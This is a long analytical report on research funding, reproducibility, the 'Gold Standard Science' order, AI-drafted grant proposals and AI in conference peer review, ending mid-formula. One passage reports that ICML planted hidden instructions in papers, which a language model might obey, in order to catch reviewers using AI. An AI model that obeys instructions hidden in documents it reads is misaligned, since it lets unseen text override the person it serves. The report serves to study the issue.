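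The funder also rejects two drugs that work. If it has a fixed budget and plenty of other candidates, it still benefits overall, because it can spend the savings on testing those. If it has only these 20, the harm to patients from losing two good drugs may far outweigh the money saved on trials. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* (Kane and Kimmelman, 2021) compares laboratory research to a diagnostic test that picks treatments for further development, and points out that nobody knows how often it misses treatments that work.

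A funder can also learn about its whole portfolio from a sample. If it tries to replicate 100 randomly chosen findings and half the attempts succeed, the replication rate for the whole portfolio is probably between 40% and 60%, whether it has paid for 1,000 findings or 100,000. It could also compare fields or types of grant, though it would need a separate sample for each. But the completed replications have to be a random sample. SCORE drew its papers at random but completed replications only where it could find a willing team and the work was feasible, so its results may not represent the expensive studies that a funder most wants to know about.

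Forecasts could help a funder decide what else to replicate. Groups of people in SCORE were right 76% to 78% of the time when they predicted whether a finding would replicate. The algorithms SCORE tested were not consistently effective, but they predate today's best language models. Tyner's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports on a public contest, begun in 2025, to find better algorithms.

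Honest researchers often publish findings that fail to replicate, and Manso's model suggests that people who expect to be punished for failure will stick to safe ideas. A funder might do better to penalize only what the researcher controls, such as refusing to share materials or leaving the method out of the paper.

### The dispute over "Gold Standard Science"

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It covers research that federal agencies fund or conduct, as well as the science they use to make decisions. Under the order, science should be reproducible, transparent, collaborative, built around hypotheses that evidence could disprove, and subject to unbiased peer review. Scientists should be open about error, question their own assumptions, accept negative results, and have no conflicts of interest.

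Scientists object to who applies that list, though few would object to the list itself. Under the order, a senior appointee chosen by the agency's head is responsible for handling alleged violations. Until agencies write new scientific integrity policies, they must also return to the ones they had on January 19, 2021, the day before President Biden took office, according to ASME's *White House Issues 'Restoring Gold Standard Science' Executive Order*.

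The order seems to have changed fairly little on paper at NIH. The agency's August 2025 plan consists largely of things it was already doing, including the 2016 rigor rules, the data-sharing policy and the replication program. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026), released in September, likewise presents the agency's scientific work as following the order's principles.

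Supporters regard the order as overdue. Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed it in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*. The order also tells agencies to protect employees who hold dissenting scientific views, which would be useful if agencies did so regardless of what those views were.

Critics think the "gold standard science" order gives officials an excuse to dismiss findings they dislike. David Michaels and Wendy Wagner argued in *Science* that it allows political appointees to override agency scientists, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump's "gold standard science" order gives politics control over public health*. Barbati-Dajches (2026), in *A Not So Happy Anniversary*, contends that it has weakened the policies that let government scientists work independently and speak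 honestly about their findings. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression*, write that agencies have cited the standard when removing scientific information from public view. Their organization tracks changes to government environmental websites, so they are well placed to notice removals. However, the last two pieces were published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against the administration's science policies.

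The administration has not always met the order's standard itself. In January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that Energy Secretary Chris Wright broke the law when he assembled a small group of like-minded scientists to write a report that played down the effects of greenhouse gases. The Wildlife Society points out that EPA had used this report to support a proposal to drop greenhouse gases from vehicle emission standards, even though the order demands unbiased peer review. The ruling did not decide whether the group's science was right.

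The replication projects partly support both sides. They show that officials have good reason to be cautious about a single published study, but also that almost any study has some shortcoming. An agency that refused to rely on papers without available data would have to ignore about three-quarters of the papers SCORE checked, including many that are correct. Such a rule would especially affect research on pollution and health, because researchers often cannot publish patients' records. Ignoring a study is rarely neutral, since an agency that sets aside evidence that a chemical is harmful will usually leave the chemical on the market.

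Even the word "reproducible" leaves room for discretion. The SCORE researchers call a result reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same answer. NIH calls it reproducible if independent researchers can confirm it using several different methods, which is a much harder standard to meet. An official could accept one study under the easier definition and reject another under the harder one. To guard against this, an agency could publish its tests before it looks at the evidence and apply them to every study it considers, including those that support what it already wants to do.

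## What happens when grant proposals become cheap to write?

When a funder chooses which applicants to support, it has little to go on except their records and written proposals, since replications come years later. Until recently, a convincing proposal took weeks to write. Language models can now draft one in hours, which weakens the funder's main defense against adverse selection.

### What the effort used to reveal

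In economics, a costly signal is an action that reveals something hidden because it is harder for some people than for others. A strong proposal is a costly signal in Gross and Bergstrom's contest model because a good idea takes less work to write up well than a poor one.

The work of writing a proposal also discouraged people who had little chance of winning. Suppose a grant is worth $60,000 to a biologist in salary and career prospects, and she values her time at $80 an hour. If the proposal takes 150 hours, it costs her $12,000, so she will apply only if she thinks her chance of winning is above 20%. If AI cuts the work to ten hours, the cost falls to $800 and she will apply if she thinks her chance is above about 1.3%, even to programs that barely fit her research.

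In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (2026), an Australian researcher describes drafting a grant application with PRISM, a free writing tool from OpenAI. The researcher gave it the criteria for a national medical research grant, a guide to good applications, and the title and aim of the researcher's own earlier, failed application. After two hours and about twenty more prompts, the new application was nearly finished and flowed better than the old one. The central idea still came from a person, but a reviewer could not have told how little thought went into the rest.

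Applicants may waste less time if proposals are easier to write, and losing polish as a signal would be partly good, because it always partly reflected fluent English or a good university grants office. But in the contest model, if AI made every proposal twice as easy to write, applicants would spend the saved time improving their proposals for as long as reviewers could see the difference. By the time they stopped, the text would no longer help the funder choose.

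### How fast are applications growing?

Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, director of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), collected figures from 12 funders for a 2026 article in *Nature*. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications rose 17% between 2022 and 2024, and 57% between 2022 and 2025. The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

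The proposals also seemed to get better. The share below the quality threshold fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Rees and Wilsdon think AI explains a significant part of the growth in applications, but they say nobody can yet pinpoint its effect.

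At the European Research Council (ERC), for example, the causes of rising application numbers are hard to separate. Its Starting Grants give early-career researchers up to about €1.5 million over five years. The ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025) reports 4,807 applications for the 2026 call, 22.4% more than the year before. The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) reports 7,710 for the 2027 call, a further increase of 60.4%.

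| | 2026 call | 2027 call |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4,807 | 7,710 |
| Budget | €705 million | €594 million |
| Grants | 421 | up to 373 |
| Success rate | 8.8% | about 4.8% |
| Years since PhD | 2 to 7 | 0 to 10 |

The last row matters a great deal. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) notes that the wider eligibility window let thousands more researchers apply. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026), a digest of a *Nature* report, says that applications from outside the European Union have also increased.

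If demand had grown by another 22%, the ERC would have received about 5,900 applications, 1,800 fewer than it did. Many of the additional applications probably came from newly eligible people. But the change in eligibility cannot explain the earlier increases, or why applications for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, rose 37% between 2024 and 2026. The smaller budget made less difference to the success rate, which would have been only 5.5% even with 421 grants.

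In Britain, applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants it funded halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. The success rate therefore fell by more than 70%. Part of that period came before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be the only cause. Falling success rates also lead to more applications, because a researcher who wins one time in ten has to apply twice as often to win as many grants as one who wins one time in five.

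### AI use in NIH and NSF proposals

Funders rarely release rejected proposals, which makes it hard to tell whether AI helps people win grants. To get around this, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained about 5,700 confidential submissions to NIH and NSF from two large American universities for *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*. They also examined the public abstracts of about 131,000 awards. Both sets covered 2021 to 2025.

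The study measured AI use by having GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021 and comparing the words in the two versions. It used the differences to estimate what share of the sentences in a newer abstract a language model had changed. The share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. Individual abstracts fell into two clusters, one near zero and another around 10–15%.

They then compared proposals by the same investigator, so that differences in talent would not distort the result. Moving from low to high AI use (25th to 75th percentile) was associated with about a four-percentage-point higher chance of NIH funding, for example 24% rather than 20%. They found no significant link at NSF, although the sample of 1,600 proposals may be too small to detect a weak one.

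NIH awards with high AI use also led to about 5% more papers in their first year or two, but there was no significant increase in highly cited papers. At NSF there was again no link. Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH may reward incremental projects that are sure to produce papers, and that AI helps applicants tailor their proposals to this preference, but they call the explanation speculative.

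The loss of distinctiveness appeared at both agencies. Qian and colleagues used software to convert each abstract into a set of numbers representing its content, then measured how far those numbers were from the ones for everything the agency had funded the year before. High AI use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points among NSF awards and four among NIH awards. Having a model rewrite the 2021 abstracts hardly changed their distinctiveness, so the projects, and not just their wording, seem to have become more similar to recent awards.

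A shift of four or five points hardly matters for one grant. It matters more if it happens across thousands of grants and repeats, since this year's awards become next year's examples of what wins. But AI may not be the cause, because researchers may use it most for routine proposals they would have written anyway. The method also cannot detect when a model suggested an idea but left no trace in the abstract.

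### When proposals look alike

A funder gains less from selection when proposals are similar in quality, and the selection model gives a rough estimate of how much less. With three reviewers and 10% of proposals funded, the gain from selection was 1.22. If the spread in quality halves and reviewers' errors stay the same size, the gain falls to 0.38.

The gain falls by more than half for two reasons. The best projects are now only half as far above average, which by itself would reduce the gain to 0.61. Reviewers also find it harder to pick out these projects, because their errors are now large compared with the differences between proposals.

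AI might instead make proposals look more alike while the projects behind them differ as much as ever. The table shows both cases.

| | Reliability of three reviewers | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.49 | 1.22 |
| Texts differ half as much, projects as much as before | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Texts and projects both differ half as much | 0.19 | 0.38 |

The last row could be good for science, even though it looks worst. According to RoRI's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*, AI raises the "quality floor" while the ceiling stays the same. If weak projects actually improve, the average rises too, and the funder has less need to select. In the middle row, weak projects are no better than before, and the funder is more likely to pay for them.

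To get back to a reliability of 0.49, the funder would need twelve reviewers per proposal instead of three. With 57% more proposals, it would need more than six times as many reviews.

More applications could still help a funder if they included good ideas that nobody used to have time to write up. If applications rose by 57% and the number of grants stayed the same, the success rate would fall from 10% to 6.4%. The gain from selection would then rise from 1.22 to 1.37, provided the new proposals were as good and as varied as the old ones and reviewers judged them as accurately. But the evidence from NIH and NSF makes it more likely that many new proposals will resemble what the agencies already fund.

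### Limits and bans

In July 2025 NIH announced that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original work. It also limited each principal investigator to six applications a year.

The cap stops anyone from submitting dozens of machine-written proposals, but most investigators submit far fewer than it allows. Someone who used to write two applications a year can triple that without breaking the rule.

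The ban on AI-written applications is hard to enforce. A method that estimates AI use across thousands of abstracts can be much less reliable for judging one applicant. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applications are largely AI-written, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 125 applications, 45 of them by mistake. Rees and Wilsdon call bans "impossible to enforce". A ban could make adverse selection worse if honest researchers obey it and others don't.

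Other funders have tried to reduce repeat applications. The ERC's 2027 rules limit how many proposals a researcher may submit (UKRO, *The ERC releases its 2027 Work Programme*). Britain's Natural Environment Research Council stopped accepting resubmissions of rejected proposals unless it had invited them, a policy that one critic called "brutal" (Times Higher Education, *Beware 'one strike and you're out' submission rule, UKRI warned*, 2025). Such a rule saves a lot of reviewing, but because reviewers disagree so much, it also denies a second review to many proposals that were merely unlucky.

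### UKRI's eight measures

In September 2026 UKRI announced eight changes to how it assesses applications, starting in October. It wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031.

| Measure | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Limit demand for popular calls, working with universities | Universities have to make the first selection and may do it badly |
| Fund strategic priorities through larger, longer awards | Each mistake costs more |
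| Let program directors choose how to assess each call | Applicants face different rules each time |
| Interview applicants for higher-risk awards | Confident speakers gain an advantage |
| Have applicants review one another's proposals more often | The reviewers are also rivals |
| Test rejection by staff before peer review | Staff may not know the field |
| Try scoring proposals on several weighted criteria | Applicants write to the formula |
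| Test AI on past applications | The AI may learn to repeat past mistakes |

Limits on the number of applications usually apply to institutions. In *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, Salmon (2026) mentions a UKRI doctoral training competition that let each organization lead only one application. A university knows its own researchers better than UKRI does, so information asymmetry may be less of a problem when the university chooses. But it also has its own favorites, and according to an earlier review for UKRI, institutions may have less experience of selection. Some of the work also moves to a university committee, where it no longer counts toward UKRI's processing time.

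Larger awards mean fewer competitions to run, but they suit some subjects better than others. Hetan Shah, the British Academy's chief executive, said at an event in November that bigger isn't always better in the humanities and social sciences.

Interviews come closest to restoring the signal that written proposals used to give. Someone who let a model write the proposal will struggle with questions that someone who has thought hard about the project can answer fairly easily. But interviews take a lot of panel members' time, and UKRI plans to use them only for some awards.

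### Applicants as reviewers

In distributed peer review, everyone who applies to a call must review some of the other applications, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications. If each applicant reviews eight, each proposal gets eight reviews, whether there are 100 applications or 10,000.

Using eight reviewers instead of three would also restore much of the gain lost when proposals look alike. In the table's middle row, where only the texts have become more alike, it raises the gain from 0.77 to 1.09, if applicants review as reliably as ordinary reviewers.

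Astronomers have tested the idea on requests for telescope time. In a trial at the European Southern Observatory, published by Wolfgang Kerzendorf and colleagues in 2020, 172 applicants each reviewed eight proposals. Their judgments agreed with those of the ordinary panels about as well as panels agree with each other. ALMA, a large radio observatory in Chile, has used the method for most of its proposals since 2021. UKRI describes trials by its social science and biology councils as promising.

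The European trial shows that applicants can judge proposals roughly as well as a panel, which is a fairly low standard. The trial used volunteers, and they stood to lose a few nights on a telescope, which is less serious than losing the grant that pays their staff.

Applicants who review each other's proposals also have a reason to mark rivals down. The gain is small in a big competition, because eight harsh reviews barely affect the reviewer's own rank among hundreds. Funders can remove most of the temptation by dividing applicants into groups that compete for separate money and having each group review another group's proposals. They could instead reward reviewers whose scores match the others', but this would encourage people to give safe scores to unusual ideas.

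The duty to review also makes applying costly again. If the biologist must spend three hours on each of eight reviews, her total cost rises from $800 to $2,720, and she'll apply only if her chance of winning the grant is above 4.5%. This deters long shots without wasting all of her effort, since the funder needs the reviews, but it stops working if she asks a language model to write them.

### Judging the person

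If anyone can produce a good proposal, funders could pay more attention to what applicants have already done, as Rees and Wilsdon recommend. They suggest using AI to build profiles of applicants from their publications, collaborations, methods and careers, and to check whether each applicant's record supports the claims in the proposal.

A record of good work is much harder to fake than a proposal, but it also depends on earlier funding. Even if no reviewer is biased, a funder that relies more on records will widen gaps like the one between the Dutch researchers who narrowly won an early grant and those who narrowly lost. RoRI acknowledges this danger, particularly for early-career researchers, less prestigious institutions and new fields.

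Whole subjects can remain neglected in the same way. Trattner and LaRosa compare two projects on how AI systems deliver news. One concerns a language with few speakers and no data set yet, while the other concerns a widely used English system for which the researcher already has data and early results. A panel could reasonably call the second more feasible, but if panels always do so, the less common language will remain poorly studied because little work has been done on it before.

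A funder could reduce the problem by judging what people achieved relative to the money they had, and by keeping a separate budget for newcomers. It would still need proposals, interviews or a lottery to choose among the newcomers.

### Can AI score proposals?

Thelwall and colleagues tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 2,267 British applications from 2023. The applications came from four open calls in engineering, physical science and social science. UKRI kept them in a secure system with no internet connection, so the researchers could not use the larger commercial models. They gave each model the official criteria and averaged up to ten scores per proposal, varying the wording of the instructions slightly each time.

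| Who is compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One reviewer with another | 0.24 |
| Best AI model with one reviewer | 0.19 |
| One panel member with another | 0.38 |
| Best AI model with one panel member | 0.14 |

The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, was nearly as good as a single reviewer at predicting another reviewer's score. It was much worse than a reviewer at predicting a panel member's score, partly because panel members saw the reviewers' scores before giving their own. Given two proposals, the model would pick the reviewers' favorite 57% to 61% of the time.

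These figures probably understate what AI can do. The models were small or medium-sized and well behind the best by late 2026. They also received only two sections of each application, with nothing about the team or budget. But more text does not always help. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes an earlier test on 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994, in which the same Gemma model agreed more closely with experts when given only the title and summary.

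In the selection model, if the AI makes different errors from the reviewers, the correlation of 0.19 between its scores and theirs implies a correlation of about 0.39 between its scores and true quality. A funder that used only the AI would then get a gain of about 0.68, compared with 0.86 for one human reviewer. If a funder with three reviewers replaced one with the AI and gave each score its proper weight, the gain would fall from 1.22 to 1.17, and reviewers would do a third less work. Adding the AI to all three reviewers would raise the gain to about 1.28.

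The assumption about errors may well be wrong. If a model and the reviewers both favor fluent writing, their agreement makes the model look more accurate than it is. Applicants can also run their drafts through the same models until the scores improve. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, Rees warned that a system with AI used by both applicants and funders would just "measure how well agents simulate what funders have previously rewarded". UKRI's plan to compare AI with past decisions cannot rule this out, because an AI could match those decisions perfectly by repeating their mistakes.

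Thelwall and colleagues would use AI mainly to find the weakest proposals, replace one early reviewer or check for bias. They also note that UKRI now leaves most of the funding decision to academic reviewers and panels, and would take on more of the responsibility itself if it used an AI instead.

### The CRANE call

CRANE is a network for cybersecurity researchers, funded by UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council. In June 2026 it invited proposals for short pilot projects, offering up to £50,000 each from a total of about £580,000. The call document, CRANE (2026), said that the network might use AI tools in its initial assessment, but that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and a panel would decide the final ranking.

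Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported in September that AI had rejected half of the proposals in the call before anyone had read them. After a backlash from academics, CRANE promised to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

Thelwall and colleagues had suggested that using AI alone might be acceptable for small grants, where expert review costs too much relative to the money at stake. CRANE's awards were small, but applicants still objected. They had some reason to, because anyone reading the call document could easily have expected a person to look at every proposal.

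Rejecting half of the proposals is also much riskier than rejecting only the clear failures. If CRANE's tool were about as accurate as the best model in the British study, rejecting half would eliminate nearly a quarter of the best tenth of proposals. A single human reviewer rejecting half would eliminate about 17% of them. If the AI rejected only the bottom tenth, it would eliminate about 2%.

The la Caixa Foundation in Barcelona uses AI more cautiously. In one round, its system flagged 122 of 714 biomedical proposals as having little chance, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a digest of a news report. Two people checked the flagged proposals and reinstated 46. The foundation funded 34 of the 638 proposals that went to specialists, or about 5%. At that rate, two or three of the 46 would have won, and probably fewer because the AI had ranked them low. The human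 check therefore saved few winners, but it gave 46 more proposals a specialist review and showed the foundation how often its reviewers disagreed with the AI.

CRANE could learn the same from its second review if it hides the AI's verdicts from the reviewers and then counts how many AI-rejected proposals it now funds.

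## Can journals and conferences still check research that machines write?

Funders that can no longer learn much from a well-written proposal will probably rely more on what applicants have published. Publications are already their main evidence that earlier grants produced something. Peer review of papers costs funders very little because journals and conferences organize it and researchers mostly review without pay. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) points out that institutions use publication as an early sign of quality when they award jobs, tenure and grants, since the impact of research may take years to appear.

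ICLR (2026) received 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers for its latest conference. If a review takes four hours and an hour is worth $80, their work was worth about $24 million. No funder budgets for this work, so a funder might not notice if reviewers let a language model read the papers for them.

### The surge in submissions

The strain is easiest to see at the big AI conferences. Computer science conferences review full papers, and a place at a leading one can count for as much as a journal article, as *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains. The table covers four of the largest. The 2022 figures and the NeurIPS estimate come from *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026), and the AAAI figures come from *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026).

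| Conference | Submissions in 2022 | Submissions in 2026 | Growth | Reviewers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 3,422 | 19,525 | 5.7 times | 18,054 |
| ICML | 5,630 | 24,661 | 4.4 times | 17,886 |
| NeurIPS | 10,411 | about 29,700 (estimate) | 2.9 times | 21,921 (in 2025) |
| AAAI | – | over 30,000 | doubled since 2025 | over 28,000, including senior members |

The NeurIPS estimate assumes that submissions grew as fast as they had the year before, when NeurIPS received 21,575. AAAI coped by nearly tripling its committee in one year, which meant recruiting less experienced people. ICLR's submissions grew by about two-thirds in a year, from 11,672 in 2025 (Jayaram and colleagues).

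Preprint servers, where authors post papers before peer review, have grown more slowly. The largest, arXiv, had received 2,980,812 submissions by March 12, 2026, according to its page *Monthly Submissions* (2026). In 2022 its founder, Paul Ginsparg, expected it to reach three million articles in four and a half years, and it took about four. The economics newsletter paulgp found that the number of machine-learning papers grew 18% a year both from 2022 to 2024 and from 2024 to 2026. At that rate the field's output nearly doubles in four years, but submissions to ICML more than quadrupled.

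So AI-written papers cannot be the whole explanation. Many more researchers probably now aim for these conferences, and authors resubmit rejected papers. If they resubmit every paper until a conference accepts it, and each conference accepts a quarter of submissions, each paper goes through review four times on average. Other fields may have less to worry about for now. In paulgp's comparison, only SSRN, a preprint server popular with social scientists, clearly sped up.

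### How consistent was review before the surge?

In 2014 NeurIPS gave a sample of its papers to two independent committees. The committees reached different decisions on about 25% of them, according to *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025). NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, with more than five times as many submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

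As with grant reviewers, chance accounts for much of the agreement. In 2014 each committee accepted about 22.5% of papers, and two committees choosing at random at that rate would disagree on about 35%. If they disagree on 25%, each has accepted 12.5% that the other rejected, which is more than half of the papers it accepted.

Under the earlier selection model, this disagreement implies a correlation of about 0.47 between the committees' underlying judgments, almost the same as the reliability of three grant reviewers. A conference paper was therefore useful but weak evidence of quality even before language models. The two experiments also suggest that growth alone does not necessarily make review less consistent, though reviewers in 2021 could not have ChatGPT write their reviews.

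### What detectors can and cannot tell

At least 17.5% of computer science abstracts on arXiv showed signs of AI writing by 2024, according to research cited by Jayaram and colleagues, who expect the share to be much higher now. They also cite an analysis in which Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as written entirely by AI.

As with grant applications, AI detectors are a poor basis for accusing an individual. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 600 of the roughly 60,000 ICLR reviews that people wrote. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often mistook human-written reviews polished with AI for reviews written by AI.

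ICLR handled AI-written reviews sensibly. It ran two detectors and told area chairs (the senior researchers who oversee reviewers) only about reviews that both had flagged as entirely AI-written. It asked the chairs to judge the quality of those reviews themselves, since a bad review is a problem whether or not AI wrote it.

ICML hid instructions in papers where a person would not see them but a language model might obey them, and caught several hundred reviews this way. A review that follows a hidden instruction is much stronger evidence of model use than a detector's score. But the method catches only reviewers who give the paper to a model and don't notice the instruction's effect on the review.

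AI-written papers can get past reviewers too. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written entirely by its AI system to an ICLR workshop, with the organizers' permission. One scored well enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as agreed. Workshops have lower standards than main conferences, but Sakana's models were much weaker than those of late 2026.

Paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers or places on author lists, did not need AI to infiltrate whole journals. In 2023 Hindawi, a publisher owned by Wiley, retracted more than 8,000 articles after finding signs of systematic manipulation. Language models make fake papers cheaper to produce and remove some of the clumsy phrasing that used to expose them.

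By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, as Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* A funder can't learn much from a disclosure alone, because the AI may have tidied the introduction or found the proof.

A funder that counts papers has a simpler problem, which is that the count rises when papers become easier to write. Qian and colleagues found extra papers from NIH awards with high AI use, which could be an early sign of this inflation.

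### Rejecting papers before review

Invented references are one of the few faults of AI writing that outsiders can prove. ICLR's software extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. It made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs and then program chairs checked the flagged references. At least three people looked at each flagged paper before ICLR rejected it without review, and authors could appeal. This process takes far more work than inventing a reference, which a model can do in a second. It also catches only careless authors, who can run the same check themselves before their next submission.

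arXiv now bans scientists for a year if their papers contain invented references or other obvious AI output, according to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026). Its computer science section had already stopped taking review articles and position papers, which argue for a view, unless they had passed peer review elsewhere. NeurIPS (2026) went further with position papers and required people to write them, with AI used only for copy-editing and similar changes. An essay has no proof or experiment to check, so a rule about who wrote it makes more sense there than it would for a theorem.

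ICLR has also limited each author to 20 papers at its 2027 conference, and authors who have never published at a major AI conference may submit only one. If authors exceed their quota, ICLR rejects the excess at random.

The limit of 20 will do little, because fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. The limit on newcomers matters more. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review, and about 40% of those, or 8% of all submissions, came from people who had submitted several such papers. Removing all of these roughly 1,600 papers would offset only about a fifth of a single year's growth in submissions. ICLR expects the numbers to be much higher for 2027, so the rule could remove more papers then.

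These papers did worse than average. ICLR rejected a quarter of those without a qualified reviewer among their authors before review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by committee members. But some were excellent, and ICLR admits that the rule may tempt experienced researchers to sell or lend their names as co-authors on newcomers' papers. The rule, meant to save reviewers' time, would then make author lists less accurate.

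Conferences could also charge submission fees, as many economics journals have long done. If an acceptance is worth $5,000 to a researcher, a $100 fee deters only submissions with less than a 2% chance of acceptance, which is roughly what a conference would want. But $100 is a much bigger obstacle for a student in a poor country than for a company that generates papers by the dozen, so a conference would need waivers and rules to prevent their abuse.

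### Making authors review

Reviewers are agents too, and they also face moral hazard. A reviewer can save an afternoon by skimming a paper and having a model write the report, which may look better than a report by someone who read the paper carefully.

Conferences have leverage over reviewers that a research funder often lacks, because many reviewers also want their own papers accepted. The large AI conferences now require many authors to review. ICML may reject all of a reviewer's own papers if the reviewer fails in their duties, and it gives the best 25% of reviewers free registration. NeurIPS may reject the papers of people who write particularly poor reviews, and its *Refining the Review Cycle* describes a similar pilot for area chairs. AAAI can ban people for several years for offenses such as secretly resubmitting papers to get around its limits.

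The penalties are harsh on coauthors. A student can lose a year's work because a professor reviewed somebody else's paper badly. The penalties also did not prevent widespread rule-breaking at ICML 2026. Kim and colleagues report that in an anonymous survey afterward, 22.5% of the reviewers forbidden to use AI said they had used it anyway. Among those allowed to use AI only for limited help, 36.5% admitted at least one use that the rules banned. Some blamed their workload, and others were unsure which uses counted as help and which as judgment.

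The true rate may be higher. Pangram's software classified only 52.2% of reviews under the complete ban as human-written. Either many more reviewers used AI than admitted it or the detector made many mistakes, and the survey cannot show which.

Having authors review each other's papers also depends on anonymity. During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of many authors and reviewers. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed immediately. ICLR had to restore all scores to their pre-discussion values and assign new area chairs.

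### Three trials of AI in reviewing

AI could also help honest reviewers do a better job. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues randomly chose about half of the 44,831 reviews for automated feedback. Their system, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, flagged vague comments, questions the paper might already answer, and unprofessional tone. Only the reviewer and the program chairs saw the feedback, which cost about 50 cents per review.

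Reviewers who got feedback revised 26.6% of their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. But the feedback lengthened the average review by only about 14 words, and a clearer review can still be wrong. The system did not suggest new criticisms, so it could not help a reviewer who had missed the main flaw.

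In ICML's 2026 trial, Kim and colleagues worked with the organizers to randomly assign some papers and reviewers to either a complete ban on AI or a policy that let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their own text. The committees accepted 27.0% of papers under one policy and 26.5% under the other. Average scores and reviewers' confidence were almost identical, but reviews under the permissive policy were slightly longer.

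This is reassuring for anyone who feared that AI would make reviewers too generous. But two policies can produce the same acceptance rate while accepting different papers, and nobody knew which papers deserved acceptance. Rule-breaking also made the two groups more alike than ICML intended. NeurIPS designed a trial for 2026 that could reveal more about how reviewers use AI, because it records reviewers' full exchanges with the model.

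AAAI's 2026 conference went furthest, giving an AI-written review to all 22,977 papers that reached full review. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test a calculation and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

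The AI did not score papers or replace any human reviewers. In the follow-up survey, respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, by the widest margin for spotting technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews focused too much on minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed things a person would probably have caught.

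These opinions come from people who chose to answer, so they are weak evidence of accuracy. Only 13.8% of the committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

### AI can catch errors that people miss

Better evidence comes from papers with known mistakes. Jayaram and colleagues, who work at Google, tested their own tool on 26 papers in mathematics and computer science. The papers contained 29 errors in proofs or equations that later led to corrections or retractions. The tool splits a paper into sections, uses more computing on the difficult ones and then combines the findings. It found 89.7% of the errors, compared with 55.2% for a single request to the same model.

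People had missed all of these errors at first. Kim and colleagues cite another experiment in which someone inserted a flaw into a paper at a major machine-learning conference, and only one of 79 human reviews mentioned it. Unlike a machine, a reviewer with five papers to read in two weeks cannot check every line.

The 89.7% still overstates how easily a conference could use the tool, because it measures how many errors the tool finds but not how many false alarms it raises. If a model lists ten possible problems each time and has a one-in-ten chance of including the serious one, a person has to check about 100 complaints for each real error. Google designed its tool to reduce this problem, but when it offered the tool to authors before they submitted to ICML, only 64.8% of survey respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. The model may also have seen some of the retraction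 notices during training.

Even so, 35.4% of the ICML authors who answered said the tool had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. At STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, 11.6% said the same. Some of those gaps would otherwise have appeared in published papers.

### When author and reviewer share a blind spot

AI reviewing is most attractive when AI also writes the papers, because people can't read papers as fast as machines write them. But the reviewer may then miss the same errors as the author. A model that accepts a false step while writing a proof may well accept it again while reviewing.

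Suppose that 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and that an AI checker misses 10% of such errors. The authors run the checker and fix everything it finds, so 100 flawed papers reach the conference. The conference then uses another AI checker that is just as good. If m is the share of errors each checker misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

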